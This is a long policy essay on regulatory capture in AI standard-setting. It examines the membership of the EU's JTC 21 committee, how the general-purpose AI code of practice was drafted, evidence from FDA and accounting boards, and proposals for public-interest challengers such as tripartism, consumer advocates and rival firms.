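Five commissioners who all trained at the same laboratories may protect the public little better than one would. Reformers therefore often propose reserving seats for people from outside the industry, such as FINRA's public governors. Europe has tried two versions of this for AI. Outsiders sit alongside companies on CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. For the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, independent experts wrote the text, and developers and others commented on it.

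### How JTC 21 produces a standard

The AI Act requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or for running power grids, to manage risks and use suitable data. It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable or when data are good enough. JTC 21 fills in those details. Companies don't have to follow its standards, but one that does gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A standard goes through five stages:

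1. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on a topic, such as risk management.
2. One of JTC 21's five working groups writes a draft. Its members speak for themselves and their employers, and the group's convenor judges when they have reached a consensus.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. Each has a "mirror committee" of its own members, which agrees on a single national position.
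4. The draft goes out for public comment. The working group revises it, and the national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission assesses the result. If it approves, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

National votes are weighted by population, according to *Status and Future Prospects of the Standardization Framework Industry 4.0* (2025). A company that wants a lenient standard therefore has reason to join the mirror committees of large countries as well as the working group. A multinational can join a committee in every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes an anonymous expert who saw people from seven countries voice similar opinions before realising that "they all have the same line manager".

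Four organisations represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses in European standard-setting. EU law gives them a right to take part and some public money, but no vote. They can still influence the standards through the working groups. For example, Small Business Standards runs the group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But its members are businesses too, so on some questions they may want the same lenient rules that Microsoft wants.

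### Who the members are

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to the committee or whom other members described as involved. It added a few from other online sources and found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
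| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory adds the first two rows and concludes that 55% of the members it found represent corporate interests. It couldn't confirm everyone's membership and acknowledges that its list is incomplete, but it sees no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their membership more than others. I'm less sure, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has an obvious reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, and a civil servant doesn't.

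The missing members could change the result a great deal. The Commission said at the time that the committee had more than 200 experts, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number above 300. If there were 300 and the 143 were classified correctly, the corporate share could be anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on how many of the other 157 were corporate.

The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry holds a majority in JTC 21. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry was still the majority and called this a functional feature of highly technical work. In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that according to a questionnaire, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of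 JTC 21's experts. It gave no percentages and didn't say how many members had answered.

Both counts could be roughly right if they treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the table are classed as independents, the corporate share falls from 55% to 38%. The Commission doesn't say how the questionnaire classified them. A consultant may work for a developer one month and a hospital the next, so a count by employer is not much use unless consultants also name their clients. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says the membership comes largely from industry but doesn't offer a new count.

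The evidence on national mirror committees is firmer because a few publish their members. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch committees. Only 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These committees decide how each country votes, so their membership may matter more than JTC 21's.

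### A standard that industry failed to get

None of these counts shows that industry got what it wanted. One dispute comes closer to showing this, because two committees with different members considered the same text.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. ISO/IEC's SC 42 wrote it, with a Microsoft employee as editor. According to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21, American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. That would have saved money for companies that already followed it.

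But the international standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the international definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own profit. The same expert said that nobody had challenged the definition at SC 42, whose members describe the participants as almost entirely from big technology companies. People at JTC 21 did challenge it, and the committee agreed to go through the international standard line by line and depart from it where necessary.

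The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for this part of the Act. By October 2025 a separate European standard, prEN 18286, had reached public enquiry, according to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026).

This is some evidence that a more varied committee notices things that a uniform one misses. But JTC 21 was also writing for a law that defined risk differently, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that didn't fit, so even a committee of only Microsoft employees would have had a reason to change the definition. The dispute also delayed the work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies wanted such delays.

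### The code of practice

The code of practice covers general-purpose AI models, which JTC 21's standards mostly don't, including models that might help someone make a pathogen. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on the drafts. The final version appeared on 10 July 2025. Unlike a cited standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity (Mishcon de Reya, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2025).

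The rule on outside testing changed considerably between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, asked developers of the riskiest models to ensure "sufficient" independent testing before release but did not specify how much. The third draft, in March 2025, normally required an outside assessment before a model went on the market but exempted models that were safe enough.

The final code still requires outside testing, with two exceptions. A developer can skip it if the model is at least as safe as a suitable comparison model. A developer can also skip it after searching early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failing to appoint one. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

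The final rule is firmer than the first draft, but a developer could abuse the second exception by offering evaluators too little money or access. A lobbyist might well have asked for this exception, but an independent expert might also have written it, because few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous biology and a rule that nobody can follow doesn't make anyone safer. It isn't possible to tell from the drafts alone which happened.

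The list of risks changed more clearly in the developers' favour. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The third draft moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that developers only had to consider. This made the code less demanding, but the chairs may have decided for themselves that the code should focus on dangers specific to the most capable models.

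### Complaints about access

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting of the AI Code of Practice using interviews and lobbying papers. They reported that model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, according to Kroet (2025), *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Fifteen American companies took part, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Most other participants could do little at their workshops except use emojis to vote for questions and comments on an online platform.

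A Commission spokesperson replied that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for providers. A better defence would have been that the chairs needed to ask developers how a test would work in practice, and that developers wouldn't discuss their unreleased models in front of 1,000 people.

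Other complaints came as the deadline approached. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, alleged that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. If so, independent chairs may have relied on less independent staff.

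It is still hard to tell how much influence developers had. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. This shows that the chairs hadn't given Meta everything it wanted, but not how much they had conceded, since a company that hopes for more concessions will complain about any draft. The US government was also pressing the Commission, so developers' lobbying is hard to separate from diplomacy. On the other side, CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and more than 40 academics and civil society groups warned the Commission's president against bowing to industry pressure.

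My guess is that giving independent experts control of the code's text did more for outsiders than giving outsiders seats on JTC 21. To change a sentence in the code, a developer had to persuade a chair, whereas in a JTC 21 working group it can help write the first draft. But the code has less legal force than a cited standard, so developers may have fought it less hard.

### Votes on drugs and accounting

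Drug regulation offers better data because members of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory committees vote publicly and disclose their financial interests. The FDA asks these committees of outside doctors and scientists whether the evidence supports a drug, and then makes its own decision.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict of interest. Excluding everyone with a conflict would usually have made votes on particular drugs less favourable to the drug, but it would not have reversed the majority in any of them.

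Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

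If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for a drug, the same odds ratios would give a member tied only to the company a 60% chance, and one on its advisory board an 83% chance. On a committee of five untied members, replacing one with someone tied only to the company raises the chance of a favourable majority from 50% to 54%. This may help explain why Lurie and colleagues found biased votes but no reversed decisions. It also suggests that adding one independent member to a committee of developers will rarely change the outcome of a vote.

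These studies can't prove that the money caused the votes. A doctor may advise a company because she already thinks its drugs are good. The finding about competitors also may not apply to AI. A drug company's rivals often want its drug to fail, so a doctor paid by all of them has reasons to vote either way. But most AI developers would prefer a pathogen threshold of 70 to one of 50. An adviser with ties to four developers may therefore be more biased on that question than one with ties to a single developer, though she could still be fair about whether one developer's model passed.

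In accounting, board members' backgrounds seem to affect the standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that American companies follow when they report profits and assets. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, compared members' careers with the standards the board proposed from 1973 to 2007. They used large auditors' comment letters to judge whether each proposal made accounts more relevant to investors or less reliable.

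Boards with more members from financial services tended to propose standards that raised relevance and lowered reliability. This was partly because those members favoured "fair value", which records an asset at its estimated current price instead of what the company paid for it. The result didn't depend on any one member.

So a board's membership can change its standards, but this isn't necessarily capture. A former banker on the board could favour fair value because banks and fund managers may gain from it, or because investors may learn more from a current price than from one paid 20 years ago. Similarly, an AI developer's engineer who wants a different pathogen test could want it because it would benefit the developer or because it would be a better test.

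### Having the time to use a seat

Unlike members of most AI standards bodies, FASB members work full time for a salary and have to give up their previous jobs. At JTC 21, for example, experts usually have an employer that pays for their time, or they pay for it themselves.

Many organisations hardly use their seats. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) found that about 21% of the member organisations of the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes standards for websites, didn't take part in any of its groups. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If developers employ three of those five, a committee with a large majority of outsiders can still produce a text that mostly reflects the developers' views.

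The workload is heavy even for professionals. JTC 21 published guidance in March 2025 on managing the stress that the work causes experts, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A new participant also has to learn a complicated procedure, and one non-profit needed nine months to get access to documents. A delegate who arrives after the group has agreed on its definitions will struggle to reopen them.

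Money limits how much outsiders can do. The EU gives the trade unions' organisation, ETUC, about €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not only AI. At €80,000 a person, that would pay for fewer than five people. The consumers' organisation, ANEC, gets about €1.37 million and has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. The environmental organisation, ECOS, gets about €833,000 but mostly just monitors the AI work. ECOS gets more than ETUC but does less on AI, so money isn't the only constraint. ECOS may have more urgent standards to work on.

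Outsiders can't always get help in their own countries either. In the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight of 14 member states said they had no contact person to help small businesses, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work.

Expertise is a separate problem from money. A consumer advocate may understand discrimination law but be unable to tell whether three attempts per question are enough to measure a model's knowledge of biology. She can hire someone who can, but that person may have learned the subject at a developer. A standards body could pay a dozen outside experts for two or three years each and give them computing time to check other people's claims. This would probably do more than adding fifty unpaid seats, even if public-interest groups did not get the legal powers some reformers want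 for them.

### The proposed evaluations taskforce

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), proposes a permanent EU body to set standards for testing general-purpose models. Its members would come from universities, civil society, auditing organisations and government. They would update the standards about once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit the methods and results of tests by developers, evaluators and the AI Office.

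The standards would cover many details that can quietly change a result. Paskov and colleagues want rules on sample sizes and statistical tests, because a model's score can change noticeably when someone repeats an evaluation or rewords its questions. They also want evaluators to use strong methods for drawing out what a model can do, such as giving it tools or training it further. Under these rules, a developer couldn't cut the pathogen test from ten attempts to three without the taskforce noticing.

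They suggest placing the taskforce in one of two bodies. The AI Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts doesn't allow industry members, though the taskforce could still ask developers for advice. The Advisory Forum does allow them, and CEN's permanent seat there would make it easier to turn the taskforce's work into formal standards.

The Scientific Panel looks like the better choice because developers would have plenty of ways to comment from outside, and the taskforce would approve the evaluators who judge developers. But the panel's members might know too little about the newest models. Paskov and colleagues try to address this by asking developers to promise detailed documents and deep access, including to versions without safeguards. They write that success "hinges upon" direct exchange with developers' experts. Even an independent taskforce would therefore depend on developers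 for access, much as CAISI does.

They mention capture briefly, as one of several standard problems, and say more about recruitment. They warn that low salaries and restrictions on hiring people with industry ties could keep out good candidates. Relaxing those restrictions would make it easier to recruit experts but bring back some of the conflicts of interest that the panel's rules are meant to prevent. Barkow's answer, higher pay in return for limits on later jobs, would be safer but expensive.

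I also think the taskforce would have too many jobs. If it writes a standard, approves the evaluators who apply it and audits their results, it will be reluctant to find that the standard was bad. The EU could split these jobs, as the Council on Foreign Relations plan does, by having the taskforce write the standards and the AI Office check the evaluators.

### Telling expertise from capture

The Commission argues that a ban on conflicts of interest at JTC 21 would exclude companies that sell AI and deprive the committee of expertise it badly needs. A complete ban probably would, but that isn't a reason to keep the members' employers secret, since a committee can use a developer's advice and still disclose its source.

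Secrecy makes it almost impossible to find out whether the advice was good. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of 30 April 2026, she said that access to minutes and to information about the committee's composition remained an important unresolved issue (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

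A useful record would list every proposed change to a draft, who proposed it, who pays that person and whether the committee accepted it. Researchers could mark each change as making the standard stricter or more lenient. Suppose a committee accepts 60% of developers' proposals and 30% of everyone else's. Developers may have more influence, or their proposals may be better. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the names from a sample of proposals and ask experts with no stake in the result to rate them. The gap is probably due to influence if both groups' proposals get equally high ratings, but quality may explain most of it if the developers' proposals are rated much higher.

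Researchers should also check how often developers propose changes that would cost them money. An engineer who only wanted an accurate test would sometimes report that it was too easy for her own company's model. If a developer suggests 50 corrections and all of them make the test easier to pass, the developer is probably choosing which errors to mention.

Selective reporting of mistakes can bias a standard even if every correction is right. For example, a draft pathogen test might have 20 mistakes, ten that make models look more dangerous than they are and ten that make them look safer. Suppose the developers find all 20 but report only those that make models look more dangerous, and the committee fixes them. Reviewers who didn't know who had proposed the changes would approve every one, yet the finished test would make models look safer than they are. The committee would have needed someone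 with the skill, the access and a reason to look for the other ten.

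## Can challengers keep a standards body honest?

The developers in that example had no reason to report the ten mistakes that helped them, but a challenger might have one. A challenger is a person or organisation outside the dominant firms with the means to contest a standards body's decisions, such as a campaign group, an official consumer advocate or a rival firm. Most of the designs discussed so far try to make decision-makers harder to influence, whereas challengers make bad decisions more likely to be exposed.

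### Tripartism

The best-known plan for using challengers comes from the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. In their scheme, which they call tripartism, a public-interest group joins the dealings between a regulator and a firm. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, give the group three powers:

- It sees all the information that the regulator sees.
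- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute the firm under the same law as the regulator.

The powers depend on each other, because negotiators can ignore a group that has a seat but can't sue, and a group that can sue but sees no documents won't know when to do so. Workplace safety is the simplest example. A union's elected safety representative tours the factory with the inspector, gets a copy of the report, and can prosecute if the inspector won't. Most Australian states were moving towards this arrangement when the book was published.

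Ayres and Braithwaite start from a game that the political scientist John Scholz used to describe pollution control. Each year, the firm either honours the purpose of the rules or evades them, and the regulator is either flexible or strict:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm honours the rules' purpose | 100 tons of sulphur removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
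| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In a single year, the firm saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost to the firm of $3 million, which is worse for both than 100 tons removed for $2 million. They can do better if they expect to keep dealing with each other. If the regulator stays flexible until the firm cheats, evasion saves the firm $1 million once and then costs it an extra $1 million for every year the regulator stays strict.

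The familiarity that lets regulators and companies cooperate also makes corruption easier, because each side learns whether the other can keep a secret. Anyone looking for corrupt police would start with squads that deal with the same offenders for years, such as those responsible for illegal gambling. Agencies often rotate their inspectors to prevent this, but rotation also breaks up honest cooperation, and it couldn't prevent familiarity at an AI regulator with only half a dozen large developers to watch. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite argues that this risk of corruption is why regulation needs a third party, without which it will be "captured and corrupted by money power".

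Ayres and Braithwaite don't think all capture is harmful. They call it efficient capture when a regulator who comes to care about a firm's costs stops making pointless demands. For example, an AI regulator might waive some paperwork for a developer that has run a harder pathogen test than the rules require. Capture is harmful when the regulator stays flexible while the firm cheats. A good challenger would stop the cheating but leave such waivers in place.

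### When a deal stops paying

A made-up deal shows how good a challenger has to be. A lax standard is worth 100 to a developer and costs the regulator 20 in reputation and conscience, so the developer has to offer favours worth at least 20. With nobody watching, the two have 80 to share. Now add a challenger who exposes the deal with probability *q*. Exposure wipes out the developer's gain and adds a penalty of 50, so the developer expects to make

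100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 100 − 150*q*.

If *q* is 0.5, the lax standard is still worth 25, which covers the regulator's 20, so the deal goes ahead. If *q* is 0.6, the standard is worth only 10 and the deal fails. The break-even point is about 0.53. A challenger that finds a third of such deals therefore deters none of them, though it may undo some afterwards.

A larger penalty or more challengers can make up for a weak challenger. Raising the penalty from 50 to 200 lowers the break-even point to about 27%. If each challenger has a 30% chance of finding the deal, two have a combined chance of 51%, which is just too low, and three have a 66% chance. Adding challengers works only if they look in different places, because three groups that all rely on the same leaked memo are no more likely to find the deal than one.

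The developer can also try to buy the challenger's silence. This would restore its full profit of 80, so it could afford to spend almost that much on a research grant, a consulting contract or a job for the group's director. If each challenger's price is 30, buying the regulator and one challenger costs 50 and leaves a profit of 50. Buying two challengers leaves 20, and buying three brings the total cost to 110, more than the 100 the standard is worth.

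In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, too, any one group can take the firm to court, so the firm has to win over all of them. They add that some campaigners can't be bribed, and that a company would be foolish to try it with Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate. Each extra group raises the chance that the firm meets someone like him, in which case it has wasted whatever it paid the others.

If the list of challengers is fixed, a developer can count them and budget for buying them off. If the law gives one group a permanent seat, the developer can capture that group instead of the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping the role open to rivals, which they call contestable guardianship. Groups compete for the seat, members can vote out leaders who have sold out, and anyone can found a new group if the existing ones stop challenging developers. The developer then can't know in advance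 how much capture will cost in total.

Ayres and Braithwaite want information on regulatory deals to be freely available to the members of many groups, because rivals can only tell that a group has sold out if they can see what it agreed to. This openness creates a risk for AI that it doesn't for factory inspections, since detailed results from a pathogen test could help somebody make a pathogen. A legislature might have to let three or four cleared groups see everything and publish only what is safe, such as the threshold, the number of attempts and who proposed each change. The cleared groups should have different funders and hold their places for a limited time, so that outsiders can compete to replace them. This system is less open than Ayres and Braithwaite's version, and a developer would find it easier to capture.

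### Challengers that attack everything

A challenger can also do harm by attacking honest decisions. In the example, when the challenger has a *q* of 0.6, the developer loses 10 on the corrupt deal because it pays the regulator 20 for something worth 10. Suppose the same challenger also attacks 30% of honest standards, and each attack costs the developer 50 in delays and legal fees. The developer now expects to lose 15 by behaving well, so the corrupt deal is the better choice again.

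Ayres and Braithwaite think the main worry about their scheme is the zealous group. They discuss a study in which Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states and found that it prevented fewer injuries where labour was more involved. They give this finding little weight, because Scholz measured involvement by complaints per worker, and workers probably complain more where enforcement is bad.

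They also argue that groups become zealous because regulators shut them out. A group that can't tell whether a firm is cheating does best by always assuming it is, and a leader with no real results to show the members needs a public fight instead. On this view, a group that has seen the developer's test results will choose which issues to contest better than one that has seen only the press release. That seems plausible, but their argument is theoretical. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that they don't take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough, and doubts that their reforms would make regulation serve the public better.

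Tripartism also needs changes to suit a standards body. Ayres and Braithwaite designed it for enforcing existing rules, and they accept that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. A body that sets pathogen thresholds would need to hear from several groups.

### Advocates for utility customers

Governments can also employ the challenger themselves. Stein (2012), in *Perilous Proxies*, counted 45 American states with an official advocate who represents customers before the commission that sets utility prices. These advocates don't make the decision, but they can put evidence into the commission's record, dispute the company's figures and challenge the result. California's advocate can also make companies hand over information.

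These advocates seem to change decisions. Stein cites several studies in which commissions allowed utilities a lower return on equity, the profit rate on shareholders' money, when an advocate took part. States that create advocates may differ from other states in ways the researchers couldn't measure, but few other designs for resisting capture have such direct evidence.

However, a study by Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller that Stein reports found that commercial customers got all the savings, while households paid 2.0% to 2.3% more than they would have without an advocate. That is $30 to $35 on a yearly bill of $1,500. Only five states tell their advocate to represent residential customers alone, while 27 give theirs a general duty to the public interest. An advocate with a general duty can easily end up working for whichever customers are best organised.

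An AI advocate could fail in the same way. The best-organised customers of AI developers are businesses, which want models early and cheaply, while the people an engineered pathogen would kill may not be customers. So the law should require the advocate to represent people exposed to the risk, rather than "users" or "the public interest".

The federal government tried similar offices in the 1970s, and none lasted long. The advocate at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated air fares, had three lawyers and a budget of $220,000. It took part in nine fare cases and won two. The Office of Rail Public Counsel had much stronger legal protection, including a director with a fixed term. It was supposed to speak for communities and rail users who couldn't speak for themselves, but in energy proceedings it sought the views of the Edison Electric Institute and the National Coal Association, which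 were already well represented.

Stein concludes that independence helps state advocates, while federal advocates depend more on regular contact with the people they represent. Three federal offices are too few to establish this, but the rail office's experience suggests that an independent advocate can also become detached from the public.

A regulator can also weaken its own challenger. Every objection from a state advocate makes more work for the commission, so a commission that controls the advocate's budget has a reason to keep that budget small. The largest advocate budgets tend to come from fees on the utilities. In Missouri, the commission's own lawyer both represented consumers and advised the commission until the legislature moved consumer representation to a separate office. An AI agency with a devil's advocate on its own staff would have some of the same problems.

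### Consumer representatives in insurance

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) is a closer match for an AI standards body, because it drafts model laws that American states can adopt. Since 1992, it has paid for some consumer representatives to attend its meetings. For 2012, it had 18 funded and 10 unfunded representatives, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

The insurers' side is much larger. PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers* (2009) quotes one of the consumer representatives, Birny Birnbaum, who said the industry had over a thousand people there, many of them former regulators. He said the whole budget for consumer participation was $120,000, less than one lobbyist's salary.

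The law professor Daniel Schwarcz studied programmes of this kind in *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013). He distinguishes official advocates, like those for utility customers, from "tripartite" programmes that help private groups take part, for instance by paying their costs or giving them places on an advisory panel. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, report that he found considerable potential in several of the programmes and thought the two most successful forms would work best together. They conclude from his work that the representatives need to share a purpose and a focus, and that their organisations need both legitimacy and expertise. Schwarcz is well informed but not quite neutral, since Consumer Federation of America (2009) lists him among the NAIC's funded representatives.

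Texas gives some idea of how a combination might look. The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel, a state agency, can object to insurers' proposed prices and policy terms and can join rate hearings as a party. Its head was also one of the NAIC's funded representatives in 2012, so she could use what her staff had learned from insurers' filings in the NAIC's meetings. *OPIC's 2023 Achievements* (2024) reports that the office's 12 people reviewed almost 1,500 filings in a year and saved consumers $14.7 million, nearly $15 for every dollar of its budget. The savings figure is the office's own, and nobody knows what the regulator would have allowed without the office.

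The NAIC's consumer representatives can speak at meetings, but they have had trouble getting the data they need. In 2017, after a dispute over what data to collect about car insurance, an advocate quoted by Consumer Federation of America (2017) called it "a case of industry telling regulators what data regulators can and cannot have". Birnbaum gave up his seat in 2024 after 25 years because he no longer felt his work there was doing much good, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role* (2024). He is only one person, but few people can have tried harder to make such a seat work. The seats also take effort to fill, and NAIC minutes from 2025 record a search for applicants who know about property insurance, especially homeowners insurance.

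### Rival firms

A challenger can be a business as well as a charity. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies might be the best group to contest the quality of cars, and flour millers the price of wheat. Such firms have money and technical staff, which public-interest groups usually lack. Money also matters in Groseclose and Snyder's model of vote buying, where an opponent's budget makes capture expensive.

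Wansley (2019) defends what he calls "virtuous capture", in which a law strengthens a rival interest group that later pushes for rules the dominant industry had blocked. He finds this pattern in American rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change, and argues that dominant firms predictably fail to stop such laws because the threat is distant. An AI law that required outside testing might work this way by creating a testing industry with a reason to ask for more tests. Testers would tend to favour expensive tests over good ones, but their bias would at least be opposed to that of the developers.

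Developers can also police each other, but they are better at exposing favouritism than at exposing a test that is too easy for everyone. If a regulator quietly lets one developer take the pathogen test with three attempts per question while the others have to use ten, the others lose business and have the engineers to prove that the result is misleading. But if the regulator cuts the number to three for everybody, they all save money and none has a reason to complain. Rivals may also have more to gain from combining against a newcomer than from policing each other.

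### Hydrolevel and Allied Tube

Two US Supreme Court cases show how incumbents have used private standards bodies in this way. The first, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), was about a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The engineers' society wrote a boiler code that most states had made law. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades, until a small firm, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a short time delay and won over an important customer.

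A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice-chair of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues planned a letter with the subcommittee's chair, asking whether the code allowed a time delay. The company sent it to the society, whose staff passed it to the chair to answer. His reply, on the society's authority, implied that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to turn customers away from Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the society was liable under antitrust law even though it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court reasoned that the society was best placed to stop people from abusing its reputation, and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

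The wording of the boiler code had not changed. A developer could get the same result without changing an AI standard if a friendly committee chair issued an "interpretation" that no model with downloadable weights can meet the rule on safeguards. A standards body can protect itself by publishing draft interpretations, notifying the firms they would affect, and barring anyone with a stake in an interpretation from writing it.

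*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a standards vote that incumbents won by packing the meeting. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Electrical Code to allow it in more buildings. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, and many states and cities adopt it as law. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, and members then voted on it at the 1980 annual meeting, which the incumbents had packed.

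Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including employees who had nothing to do with electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

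If all 230 recruits voted against the proposal, everybody else supported it by 390 to 164. It would have passed if five of the recruits who voted against it had stayed at home. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on the operation, or more than $430 per recruit. The association rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking any. A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million before the usual tripling of antitrust damages, and the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the steel companies couldn't escape liability by treating their actions as political lobbying.

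Both challengers won, but Hydrolevel won 11 years after the letter, when it had already gone out of business, and Indian Head won eight years after the vote. A small AI developer couldn't wait that long. It would need to be able to appeal to somebody outside the standards body and get a decision within weeks.

*Allied Tube* also complicates the argument for keeping the challenger's role open, because the steel companies got in through open membership. A sensible rule would let anyone see the evidence, object and appeal, but paying a membership fee would not be enough to get a vote on the result.

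### Small laboratories and open-source developers

Small laboratories and open-source developers could easily end up in Indian Head's position. After Demis Hassabis proposed a FINRA-style body for AI models in July 2026, critics objected that it would entrench the incumbents. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in comments reported by TechCentral that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems".

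Hassabis's plan partly meets the objection. It would exempt start-ups and academic systems and give the open-source community a place on the board. But the rules would apply to any frontier model, whether or not people can download it. An exemption lowers a small laboratory's costs without giving it a say in the rules. If its next model qualifies as a frontier model, the laboratory will have to pass tests that its largest competitors helped to write. The right to appeal should therefore also belong to anyone the rules are likely to cover soon.

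The open-source seat has a different weakness, which is that people in the open-source community don't all want the same thing. They include Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer that has released its latest model openly, and academics who want models to study. Whoever chooses the seat's occupant decides which of them the board hears from. A large developer could also fund a group that claims to speak for small ones, so any group that wants the seat should have to disclose its funders.

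Open-source developers have one advantage as challengers, which is that anyone can download an open model and repeat a test on it. Suppose a standards body claims that three attempts per question are enough to measure what a model knows about biology. An outsider can run the test on an open model with three attempts and then with ten, and publish the two overall scores. If they are 55 and 65, the body needs to justify its claim, even if it keeps its results for closed models secret.

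But these developers have no more reason than Google or OpenAI to want a strict threshold, and perhaps less, because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it. They would help oppose a rule that shuts out competitors, but a standards body would still need someone else to object when a test is too easy.

### What an AI challenger would need

The history of these other challengers suggests five things that an AI challenger would need:

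- **Access to models.** A challenger that sees only documents has to trust the developer's account of its own tests, and the NAIC's representatives found out how little a seat is worth without data. The access should cover the version that real users get, with the same tools.
- **Money.** A compulsory levy on developers could pay for a challenger as well as for the people who write specifications. If an advocate's office had 12 engineers and each cost $400,000 a year, it would need $4.8 million before it bought any computing power. That is nearly half of what CAISSI has for everything. The budget shouldn't depend on how many lax standards the challenger exposes, because a challenger that deters them all would then run out of money.
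- **Technical staff.** The office should employ them itself, on contracts of several years, instead of borrowing them from developers.
- **Standing to appeal.** An outside tribunal or court should hear the appeal quickly. If the disputed change makes a test easier, the old test should stay in force until the appeal is over.
- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer can close a researcher's account, or sue over a breach of its terms of use. A regulator can cut the challenger's budget. The law should prevent all of these where the reason is criticism.

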